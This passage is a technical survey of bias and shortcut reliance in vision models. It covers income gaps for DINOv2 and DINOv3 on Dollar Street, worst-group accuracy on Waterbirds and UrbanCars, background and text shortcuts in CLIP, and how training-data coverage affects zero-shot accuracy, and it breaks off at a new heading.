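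The developers of DINOv2 and DINOv3 followed a procedure from *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022). It matches Dollar Street's items to ImageNet categories and sorts households by rounding log(income)/3 to a whole number. With natural logarithms, a household counts as low-income below about $90 a month and high-income above about $1,800. DINOv2's test covered 94 kinds of object in 16,073 images from 289 households in 54 countries. The comparison model, SEERv2, has 10 billion parameters and learned from a billion Instagram images without labels:

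| Households | SEERv2 | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 59.7 | 67.4 | 69.6 |
| Medium income | 78.5 | 83.3 | 85.7 |
| High income | 86.6 | 90.5 | 90.9 |
| Africa | 65.9 | 74.0 | 76.7 |
| Asia | 76.3 | 81.6 | 83.0 |
| The Americas | 81.1 | 86.2 | 88.0 |
| Europe | 85.6 | 89.7 | 90.7 |

The published descriptions of these gaps are inconsistent. The DINOv2 paper states that performance is 25.7% lower in Africa than in Europe and that high- and low-income households differ by 31.7%. Neither figure follows from its own table, which is the same as the one above. The DINOv3 paper gives DINOv2's regional gap as more than 17%, which does match, and its own as over 14%. Calculating all the gaps in the same way gives:

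| Gap | SEERv2 | DINOv2 | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High minus low income, in points | 26.9 | 23.1 | 21.3 |
| As a share of the high-income score | 31% | 26% | 23% |
| Europe minus Africa, in points | 19.7 | 15.7 | 14.0 |
| As a share of Europe's score | 23% | 18% | 15% |
| Low-income errors per high-income error | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.3 |

The gaps in points have narrowed with each model, but the last row shows less progress. If the error rate is the shortfall from 100, DINOv3's is still more than three times as high in low-income homes as in high-income ones, a slightly worse ratio than SEERv2's. Error rates fell for all income groups, and the proportional drop was at least as large for high-income homes as for low-income ones.

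Country and income are also hard to separate. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) reports that Dollar Street has 2,141 low-income images from Africa and none from Europe. The dataset has 280 high-income images from Africa and 1,455 from Europe.

By a rough calculation from these counts, Africa would score 75.0 and Europe 86.9 if every household got DINOv2's score for its income group, regardless of region. That 11.9-point gap is about three quarters of the actual 15.7. If every household instead got the score for its region, regardless of income, the income gap would be 7.3 points, about a third of the actual 23.1. Income therefore accounts for a larger share of the regional gap than region does of the income gap. The exact shares are uncertain because the counts come from a different version of the dataset and may define the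 income groups differently.

Part of the gap may also come from the classifiers added to DINOv2 and DINOv3 for this test, which use ImageNet's categories. If the labelled examples mostly show stoves in wealthy kitchens, a classifier may miss a cooking fire even if the model's features distinguish it well. Training a classifier on photographs from poorer homes would help show how much of the gap is in the features.

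A more recent comparison gives less support to the idea that better models close the income gap. *STAMP* (2026) proposes a way to predict how well image models will handle unfamiliar data, and tests its model rankings on 1,600 Dollar Street images. The better-ranked models were more accurate for every income group, but gained more points on higher-income homes. From DINOv2 to DINOv3, by contrast, the low-income score rose by 2.2 points and the high-income score by only 0.4. Incomes in the STAMP test range from $210 to $1,841 a month, so nearly all its households would count as medium-income in the DINOv2 test. The STAMP results therefore provide little evidence about the poorest homes, where DINOv2 does worst.

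### Does broader training data make models fairer?

Two papers argue that narrow selection of training data harms people outside the wealthy West. *Vision Models Are More Robust and Fair When Pretrained on Uncurated Images Without Supervision* (Goyal, Duval and colleagues, 2022) introduced SEERv2, a model trained on Instagram images that were not selected by content, and found it fairer and less prone to harmful labels than models trained on ImageNet. *No Filter* (Pouget, Beyer and colleagues, 2024) found that keeping only English image-text pairs, a common filtering step, made CLIP-type models worse at recognising objects from poorer households and places outside the West.

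Goyal and colleagues compared a huge collection of everyday photographs with ImageNet, a much smaller set that researchers chose for its clear objects. Pouget and colleagues changed the languages in the data but kept the same type of model, so their result is more specific about the cause. They also found that tests based on ImageNet and COCO can miss this harm or even favour the English-only model. A developer who selects data by ImageNet accuracy may therefore choose a filter that makes the model work less well for poorer countries.

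DINOv2's results complicate the claim that uncurated data produces fairer models. Its developers selected training images by their similarity to existing datasets, mostly ImageNet, yet it scored higher for every region and income group than SEERv2, which was trained on an uncurated dataset seven times as large. Among the three income groups, the gain was largest for low-income households, at 7.7 points. The models also differ in design and training method, so the comparison doesn't show that curation helped, only that a model trained on curated data can do better on poor households than one trained on more, uncurated data. Fairness probably depends more on which images are excluded than on whether the dataset is curated at all.

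Pouget and colleagues also found that training on data in all languages first and on English data afterwards avoids losing accuracy on the usual tests. SigLIP 2 was trained on a mix of English and multilingual data, as they advised. Its zero-shot accuracy on Dollar Street is 55.2%, compared with 52.1% for the original SigLIP of the same size. When given ten examples per region, it correctly identifies which region of the world a photograph came from 44.4% of the time on the GeoDE dataset, up from 36.2% for the original.

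SigLIP 2 differs from SigLIP in other ways too, so these gains can't be credited to the multilingual data alone. When Tschannen and colleagues broke the results down by income on Dollar Street and by region on GeoDE, they found little or no benefit. So SigLIP 2's higher average on Dollar Street doesn't mean that it serves poor households much better than SigLIP.

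## Backgrounds, co-occurring objects and written words as shortcuts

The income gap on Dollar Street appears only when researchers split the photographs by household. Splitting photographs by what else is in the picture can expose another kind of hidden failure, reliance on shortcuts. A shortcut, or spurious feature, is a cue that correlates with the correct label in the training data but doesn't determine it, such as the grass behind a cow. A model that relies on the grass may do well on most cow photographs but do poorly when the cow is on a beach.

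Labels alone often can't rule out a shortcut. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a thought experiment in which every training photograph shows either a waterbird on water (label 0) or a landbird on land (label 1). The labels would also be correct if the task were to recognise the background, so the data don't show whether the bird or the background is the distraction.

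Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAGE* that a CLIP caption such as "a photo of a landbird" doesn't mention the land around the bird. If most landbirds in the training data stand on land, training also moves pictures of land closer to the word "landbird". A waterbird in a field may then match "landbird" better than "waterbird".

### How an average hides a failing group

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 photographs into cows and camels, with these made-up results:

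| Group | Photographs | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Cows on sand | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Camels on sand | 450 | 441 | 98% |
| Camels on grass | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| All | 1,000 | 927 | 92.7% |

The average is 92.7%, but the model gets four out of five cows on sand wrong. A classifier that ignored the animals and used only the background would still average 90%. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group g:

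$$\text{WGA}=\min_{g}\frac{\text{correct predictions in }g}{\text{images in }g}$$

It is 20% for the model in the table and 0% for the background-only classifier.

Three common benchmarks define their groups by combining the right label with one or two shortcuts:

| Benchmark | Task | Shortcut | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land in the background | 4 |
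| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | 4 |
| UrbanCars | City car or country car | Background, plus an object such as a traffic light or a cow | 8 |

CelebA contains real photographs of celebrities, and its smallest group is blond men. The other two datasets consist of cut-out birds or cars pasted onto backgrounds, which let their makers control every combination.

Ye and colleagues report zero-shot results for five models on two of these benchmarks. AltCLIP, like ALIGN, is similar to CLIP:

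| Model | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 88.7% | 41.0% | 81.6% | 75.2% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 80.4% | 27.5% | 78.3% | 68.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 88.6% | 27.6% | 80.5% | 74.0% |
| ALIGN | 72.3% | 50.0% | 82.4% | 78.2% |
| AltCLIP | 90.3% | 37.2% | 82.9% | 80.2% |

On Waterbirds, ALIGN has the lowest average accuracy but the highest worst-group accuracy. The ResNet-50 and ViT-L/14 versions of CLIP have almost the same average accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy differs by 13 points.

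These figures depend heavily on the set-up. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports a much higher worst-group accuracy of 70.1% for OpenAI's CLIP on Waterbirds. The choice of CLIP model and the wording of the class names may explain the difference, so worst-group scores from different papers are hard to compare. In the 2022 test, CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% on land. This 18-point drop is more direct evidence of a shortcut than a low worst-group score, because the birds are the same and only the background changes.

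### 194 models on three tests

Developers often choose a model by its ImageNet accuracy. To find out whether this also gives them a robust model, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models from 16 families, including CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. The models have between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, and their 24 training datasets contain between 13 million and 12.8 billion examples. All the tests were zero-shot. The table gives rank correlations across the models:

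| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of image patches | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Larger models are usually better on ImageNet, but their size says almost nothing about their worst group on UrbanCars. Models with nearly the same ImageNet accuracy can differ enormously there:

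| Model | ImageNet accuracy | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, giant size | 85.0% | 73.6% |
| SigLIP, SO400M size | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| MetaCLIP 2, bigG size | 83.0% | 31.2% |

Sarridis and colleagues also split UrbanCars by how many cues conflict with the car. When the background and the extra object both fit the car, the correlation between model size and accuracy is 0.52. When both conflict with it, the correlation falls to 0.16. They suggest that larger models get better at using context, which helps only when the context is right. The correlation between data size and accuracy is almost the same in both cases, at 0.53 and 0.54.

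Correlations across so many models mix several causes, because larger models also tend to have newer designs and better data. The researchers therefore found 11 sets of models that differ only in size, which give 26 pairs of a smaller and a larger model:

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change in the larger model | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |
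| Pairs in which the score rose | 25 | 10 | 12 |
| Pairs in which the score fell | 1 | 16 | 13 |

They conclude that scaling up lowers worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, but the evidence for a decline is weak. For CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, accuracy goes from 72.8% to 48.8%, then 70.0%, then 78.4% as size increases. We can calculate from the published scores that the change across all 26 model pairs averages −4.2 points, with a standard deviation of about 24, so the average is not clearly different from zero. The decline also comes entirely from SigLIP and SigLIP 2, whose nine pairs average −14.9 points, while the other 17 average +1.5. Model size therefore doesn't reliably predict robustness on this test, though larger SigLIP models may have a problem that the other models don't share.

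In similar matched comparisons, increasing the patch width from 16 to 32 pixels lowered the UrbanCars score in six of seven pairs, by 6.8 points on average. It made little difference on CelebA. Finer patches may help a model separate a car from its surroundings, which matters less in a close-up of a face.

### Does curation explain the 25-point gap?

Sarridis and colleagues attribute the largest improvement to data quality. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated dataset, average 78.7% in their worst UrbanCars group. Models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which the researchers describe as unfiltered, average 54.1%. The researchers attribute this gap of about 25 points to curation alone.

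Their own averages for other datasets don't support that:

| Training data | Description in the paper | ImageNet | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | Filtered by a network, then "reinforced" | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| DFN-2B | Filtered by a network | 79.9% | 62.8% |
| LAION-2B | Loosely filtered | 71.8% | 62.2% |
| DataComp-1B | Filtered with CLIP | 77.3% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-1B | Unfiltered | 54.0% | 62.0% |
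| CommonCrawl-2.5B | Unfiltered | 75.0% | 54.1% |

DFN-2B uses the same filtering approach as DFNDR-2B, but its models do no better than those trained on loosely filtered LAION-2B. Models trained on filtered DataComp-1B have the same average on UrbanCars as those trained on CommonPool-1B, although they score 23 points higher on ImageNet. DFNDR-2B's lead may therefore come from the reinforcement step or from the models trained on it, which are mostly from the MobileCLIP2 family. CommonCrawl-2.5B may not be raw web data, since its models' ImageNet average matches that of models trained on an "unfiltered" pool five times as large.

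Model family and training data are hard to separate in the study. For example, the results for the PE family and the dataset MetaCLIP-5.4B are identical because they describe the same models. The researchers also compared seven sets of models that differ in training data but share a family, resolution and patch size. They report that models trained on larger and curated datasets tended to do better. This comparison is better evidence that training data matters than the 25-point gap, but it doesn't quantify the effect.

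The correlation with data size depends partly on very small datasets. Models trained on CommonPool's subsets of 13 and 128 million pairs score only 21.2% and 40.7% on UrbanCars. Above 400 million pairs, more data seems to add little. Models trained on LAION-2B score 1.9 points higher than those trained on LAION-400M, and scores are slightly lower with the 12.8-billion version of CommonPool than with the 1-billion version.

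UrbanCars images, such as a car pasted into a street beside a pasted cow, are unlike most photographs, so the scores don't measure how often the same errors occur in practice. Almost all the published scores are multiples of 0.8 points, which suggests about 125 images per group. If so, a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

The class descriptions are another problem. CLIP has no ready-made concept of a "country car", so the researchers used the prompt "a photo of a {subtype} car", with "compact", "sports" and "sedan" for city cars and "truck", "jeep" and "pickup" for country cars. If one set of prompts fits all the images better, the model will predict that class more often on every background, and worst-group accuracy will fall even if the background has no effect on its predictions. This could contribute to scores like 31.2%, which is worse than guessing between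 two classes.

When the researchers repeated the test with 80 standard prompt templates, the correlation between model size and the UrbanCars score rose from 0.05 to 0.19. This is still weak, but the claim that size is unrelated to robustness depends on the wording of the prompts.

### Real animals in unusual places

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, avoided composites by collecting real photographs from iNaturalist. They removed poor pictures, labelled the backgrounds by hand and tested one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, on the photographs. They kept an animal only if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5 points between backgrounds. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background formed the "easy" group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background formed the "hard" group. The resulting dataset, CounterAnimal,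 covers 45 kinds of animal in 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

The selection model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 87.8% against the sky to 41.8% in trees. Since this model helped choose the photographs, its own drop is exaggerated, but the 20 other CLIP models that Wang and colleagues tested also did worse on the hard group, by 9 to 24 points. Some of their results:

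| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop in points | Hard error rate ÷ easy error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 1.7 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 1.9 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 1.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 | 1.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models and better data reduce reliance on backgrounds, while more data alone doesn't. The LAION averages on UrbanCars agree with them about data volume, but the UrbanCars results seem to contradict them about model size. This may be because larger models make fewer errors on both groups, which shrinks the gap in points, but still make almost twice as many errors on hard photographs as on easy ones (last column, calculated from Wang and colleagues' scores). Larger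 models recognise animals better in general, but their relative dependence on familiar settings doesn't clearly fall.

Accuracy dropped less for ordinary ImageNet classifiers than for CLIP, which reverses the usual finding that CLIP is more robust. But Wang and colleagues say they built the test to expose CLIP's weaknesses, and they chose photographs on which a CLIP model did badly. A set chosen with an ImageNet classifier might favour CLIP.

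### Background reliance or similar species?

A lower score on the hard photographs doesn't prove that the background caused the errors, because a flamingo in the sky also has a different pose from one standing in water. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) therefore examines which part of each picture CLIP's answer depends on.

Their method groups similar patch tokens into clusters and blocks attention to one cluster at a time in every layer. A cluster's importance is how much the image's similarity to the predicted label drops when that cluster is blocked. They used a segmentation tool based on SAM to separate the animal from the background, and called an error background-driven if the important clusters lay mostly in the background. They used GPT-4o to judge whether the wrong label was a visually similar class, such as "cheetah" for a jaguar.

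CLIP's ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs in CounterAnimal and 46.6% of the hard ones. Backgrounds drove only 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones, while 60.4% of errors across the whole dataset came from confusing similar classes. By these figures, background-driven errors account for only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap between the easy and hard error rates.

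This probably understates the role of the background. Consider a made-up photograph of a jaguar in grassland, in which the animal and the background each add to the score for a label:

| Label | From the animal | From the background | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "jaguar" | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| "cheetah" | 19 | 3 | 22 |

CLIP labels a jaguar in grassland "cheetah". Most of the cheetah score comes from the animal, so the method would count this as a confusion between similar species. But the grassland caused the error, since the animal alone scores higher for "jaguar". An error can be both a confusion and the result of a shortcut, and the method measures only what contributes to the predicted label's score, not what made it higher than the correct label's.

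Removing the background is a better test. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) did this with OCCAM, a method that masks out everything except the object. The gap between easy and hard photographs stayed at about 10 points for a strong CLIP model trained on DataComp and about 6 points for one trained on DFN-5B. Something other than the background, such as pose or size, must explain much of the gap for these models.

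Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark, COVAR, to vary such factors separately. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen, which produced 33,000 images. They then made 11 further versions of each image, for example with the object smaller, rotated or seen from another viewpoint.

Changing only the background lowered the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 by 23.8 points on average. Accuracy barely changed for some classes and fell by over 50 points for others. Editing an image can distort the object or leave visible traces, so the new backgrounds may not account for the whole drop.

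Shrinking the object had a stronger effect. "Background errors" below are the share of a model's errors that the method attributes to the background:

| Model | New background: accuracy | New background: background errors | Smaller object: accuracy | Smaller object: background errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| LAION-2B, ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6% | 17.8% | 33.5% | 32.7% |
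| DFN-5B, ViT-H/14 at 378 pixels | 65.2% | 15.9% | 39.3% | 30.4% |
| SigLIP 2, ViT-B/16 at 512 pixels | 64.9% | 20.3% | 36.4% | 39.3% |

When an object is small, its surroundings fill most of the image and models rely on them more. Changes in viewpoint also reduce accuracy sharply, but background-related errors don't rise by a comparable amount, so these changes seem to expose a different weakness.

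Agarwal and colleagues argue that curated data reduces background reliance, but the difference they report is small. Among ViT-L/14 models tested on new backgrounds, background errors made up 15.7% of the total with DataComp-1B, 16.9% with LAION-2B and 17.1% with OpenAI's data.

### Written words

In 2021, OpenAI showed that sticking a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as an iPod. This is called a typographic attack, and it takes only a pen and paper.

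Some of CLIP's neurons respond to written names, and training on captions rewards reading them. If a photograph shows a shop sign with the words "Rosa's Bakery", its caption probably contains the name, while few of the other 32,767 captions in the batch do. Reading the sign is then the easiest way to find the right caption, and the loss doesn't distinguish between an object's name and a word that happens to be written on it.

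Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) give this explanation for CLIP's sensitivity to text and faces in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*. The Clever Hans effect means getting the right answer for the wrong reason. It is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was watching its trainer for a sign to stop, as heise online's *Smart Hans effect* recounts.

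Kauffmann and colleagues looked for such shortcuts by identifying which parts of two images make their embeddings similar. Their method, BiLRP, traces each term of the embeddings' dot product back through the network and divides it among pairs of regions, one from each image. For two photographs of garbage trucks, much of the similarity between the CLIP embeddings came from a written logo in the lower left corner.

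They then tested whether this affects classification by training linear probes to distinguish eight kinds of truck and adding the logo to every test image, so that it no longer identified garbage trucks. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% with CLIP, but only from 83.8% to 83.2% with a network trained on labels. So a classifier built on CLIP can rely on the shortcut even if it never uses CLIP's text encoder.

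A high average accuracy can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut, as it did for a COVID-19 classifier trained on X-ray embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to medical images. Every COVID-19 image came from one collection, while most healthy images came from another. Balanced accuracy was 88.6%, and the classifier got every image from the second collection right. But in the first collection, which contained both COVID-19 and negative images, it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the negative cases. That figure comes from only 25 images, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 61%. Even 21% would be a serious problem for a diagnostic tool. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP had matched COVID-19 images partly by the text printed on them.

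Larger CLIP models seem to handle written words in images better. *From What to How* (2025) searched several ViT versions of CLIP for internal components that contributed unexpectedly to confident ImageNet predictions, and found over 220 failure cases. Some involved text in the image, some involved ordinary visual shortcuts, and others involved ambiguous names such as "crane". The paper measured how reliably each model scored real images of a class above misleading ones. Larger models did better, and more detailed prompts helped most with written text. CLIP still did significantly worse than linear classifiers on text and ambiguous names, although it did better on visual shortcuts. These are ranking scores, so they don't show how often a paper label would fool a current model.

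### Do models trained without text avoid shortcuts?

Recognizing written words in images is less useful to a model trained without captions. Kauffmann and colleagues also tested SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two older models that learn by matching different crops of the same image. Neither relied on the truck logo, and adding it to every image barely changed their accuracy.

They had a different shortcut. Many ImageNet photographs of fish show a person holding the catch, and all the models found such photographs similar because of the people rather than the fish. CLIP relied especially on faces. The researchers trained classifiers for 16 kinds of fish, then tested them only on photographs that contained people, with the classes rebalanced:

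| Model | Trucks | Trucks with logo added | Fish | Fish, only photographs with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained on labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The label-trained network lost 2.0 points on fish, so photographs with people may be slightly harder in general. Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points, the largest drop in the table. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to the crops the model is trained to match. A person in the middle of the picture appears in most crops, so the model can match two of them by recognising the person, and the training does little to make it represent the fish.

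DINOv2 also learns from crops, so its image-level loss could encourage the same shortcut. Its patch loss should counteract the shortcut, because predicting a hidden patch of the fish requires information about the fish. We can't tell which effect is stronger from the SimCLR and Barlow Twins results, so DINOv2 would have to be tested itself. All the models in this experiment were also ResNet-50 networks, which are much smaller than the largest DINOv2.

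It is also unclear whether the "Elsewhere" features that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2 are a background shortcut. They look like one, but they depend on the animal being present in the image.

A direct test would fit the same kind of linear probe to DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP embeddings and compare worst-group accuracy. The result would also depend on the probe's training photographs. If they show waterbirds only on water, the probe can use the background even when the embedding represents the bird well. Researchers would need to vary how often bird and background match in the labelled photographs and see which model's worst-group accuracy drops first.

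## Rare concepts, new combinations and negation in zero-shot recognition

Backgrounds and written words mislead CLIP when a familiar object appears in an unusual setting. Zero-shot tests may not show how well CLIP recognises things that its training data barely cover, because "zero-shot" only means that the user provides no training examples. The model may still have learned from thousands of captioned pictures of the same thing. A high zero-shot score can therefore reflect either generalisation to something new or coverage, where the test resembles the training data.

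### Can CLIP recognise drawings without training on them?

Much of the debate is about drawings. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes, and ImageNet-R contains art, patterns and other renditions of 200 of those classes. Models trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs, do badly on both, while CLIP does much better.

Models with higher ImageNet accuracy usually do better on such tests too, so researchers compare CLIP with ImageNet-trained models of equal ImageNet accuracy. They call the difference effective robustness:

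$$\rho=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}-\beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}})$$

Here acc_new is the model's accuracy on the new test, and β gives the accuracy that ImageNet-trained models typically reach on that test. If CLIP gets 45% of sketches right and comparable ImageNet-trained models get 14%, ρ is 31 percentage points.

In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's high effective robustness: the size of the training set, the kind of images in it, the captions, the text prompts used at test time and the contrastive loss. To isolate the effect of the captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images. A model trained on these images with the text was no more robust than one trained on them with ordinary class labels.

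Fang and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing most of the language from a dataset that does make CLIP robust. They trained a network on 15 million Flickr images without text, then used the captions only to search for class names and fine-tuned the network on the matches. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the new tests, close to CLIP's 37.9% and 19.9%. Neither changing the prompts nor training on ImageNet with a contrastive loss explained the robustness, and earlier work had ruled out the size of the training set. They conclude that the more diverse training images are the main cause.

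That leaves open what kind of diversity matters. Varied photographs might teach CLIP more general features, or the web data might include many drawings like those in the tests.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested the second possibility in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They started with 201 million training pairs from ImageNet and a deduplicated LAION-400M. For each test sketch, they removed every training image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet image was. This removed 8.3 million pairs. A CLIP model trained from scratch on the rest scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14%, so most of CLIP's advantage remained.

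However, this procedure removed only images that closely resembled a test image. It might remove a sketch of a dog but keep sketches of cats and bicycles. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) therefore removed the whole style. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, meaning sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures. They found that at least 6.4% of the earlier study's pruned dataset consisted of renditions.

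They used the classifiers to build a dataset of 57 million photographs and trained CLIP on it. For comparison, they trained CLIP on equally large datasets that included renditions. The table gives average accuracy on test sets from which they had removed images of the wrong style:

| Training data (57 million pairs each) | Photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
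| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

CLIP's accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. Putting back only clear renditions was enough to restore the score (last row). This rules out the possibility that the drop came from losing other images, since the filter for photographs had also discarded many images it could not classify confidently, such as collages.

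The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible, and together they suggest that CLIP can often recognise a sketch of a dog without training on similar sketches of dogs, provided it has learned from photographs of dogs and sketches of other things. It learns much less about drawings from photographs alone, though its 17.8% accuracy is still far above chance. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on drawings, so some knowledge carries over from photographs to drawings.

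Mayilvahanan and colleagues used a small CLIP model and at most 57 million photographs. The relative drop was about the same from 4 million pairs to 57 million, so their results don't suggest that a larger dataset would close the gap. However, nobody has repeated the experiment with 400 million photographs.

### Accuracy and the number of training examples

Coverage also varies between objects. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, collected 4,029 concepts, mostly names of objects, from 27 test datasets. For each concept, they counted the training pairs in which it appeared in both the caption and the image, using a word search for captions and an image-tagging model for images. The image check matters because captions and images often disagree. The caption and image shared no concept in 5.3% of LAION-400M pairs and 36.5% of pairs in one Flickr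 dataset.

Across ten CLIP models, average accuracy rose in a straight line with the logarithm of a concept's frequency n:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a+b\log_{10}n$$

Each tenfold increase in frequency therefore goes with the same gain in accuracy. Suppose, with made-up values for a and b, that a concept with 100 examples has 30% accuracy and each tenfold increase adds 12 points:

| Examples in the training data | Accuracy | Extra examples for the last 12 points |
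|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | – |
| 1,000 | 42% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 54% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 66% | 90,000 |

The "exponential data" in the title refers to this. There may not be 90,000 more captioned photographs of a rare species. Over two-thirds of the concepts made up an almost negligible share of the training data, and mostly the same concepts were rare in every dataset. Collecting more web data in the same way would therefore leave them rare.

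Udandarao and colleagues checked whether the relation between concept frequency and accuracy came from near-copies of the test images in the training data, which are more likely for common concepts. They removed the 50 million training pairs most similar to the test data and retrained CLIP. Accuracy fell substantially, but the relation with frequency remained. It also held for models trained on 30 million artificial image-text pairs with a different mix of concepts, which makes it less likely that rare concepts are simply harder to recognise.

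Still, the formula compares different concepts and doesn't track one concept as examples are added. It also describes averages over groups of concepts, so it can't predict accuracy for any particular concept. Adding pictures of selected rare objects and retraining the model would show more directly how extra data affects accuracy.

To test rare concepts separately, the researchers built Let It Wag!, a set of 130,000 images of 290 rare concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 points. Some of this gap may come from classes that look alike, since a wormsnake is easy to confuse with other snakes. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on Let It Wag!, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose.

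### Familiar objects in unusual combinations

Even a common object can be hard to recognise next to something it rarely appears with. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would do so by chance:

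$$\text{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

Here p(c₁) and p(c₂) are the shares of captions that contain each word, and p(c₁, c₂) is the share that contains both. Suppose "broom" occurs in 1,000 of a million captions, and "floor" and "muffin" in 10,000 each:

| Pair | Captions with both, by chance | Captions with both, actual | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| broom, floor | 10 | 100 | 2.3 |
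| broom, muffin | 10 | 1 | −2.3 |

"Floor" and "muffin" are equally common, so their PMI with "broom" differs only because of how often each appears with it. Comparing the two pairs separates the effect of rare combinations from the effect of rare words.

Qu and Xie used an image generator to make pictures of 200,000 pairs, each combining an ImageNet class with another object or property. They tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could identify the class. Accuracy was 14 points higher for the 5% of images with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two concepts occur together than expected by chance, than for the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, but a correlation that high must come from averages over many images, because the answer for a single image is either right or wrong. The 14-point gap is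 a better guide to the size of the effect.

The generator might also draw unusual combinations badly, which would lower accuracy for a different reason. A second experiment largely avoids this problem by pasting a small picture of another object onto real ImageNet photographs. The accuracy gap between high and low PMI was still 10 points. CLIP apparently uses a companion object as evidence, much as it uses the background.

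Larger models narrowed the gap only a little on the generated images, from 14.8 points for the smallest of four CLIP models to 13.4 for the largest. Covering every combination with data isn't practical either, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of concepts. But CLIP can recombine concepts to some extent. Qu and Xie cite work in which its accuracy on combinations absent from the training data rose with the frequency of the individual concepts.

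### Near-miss captions and word order

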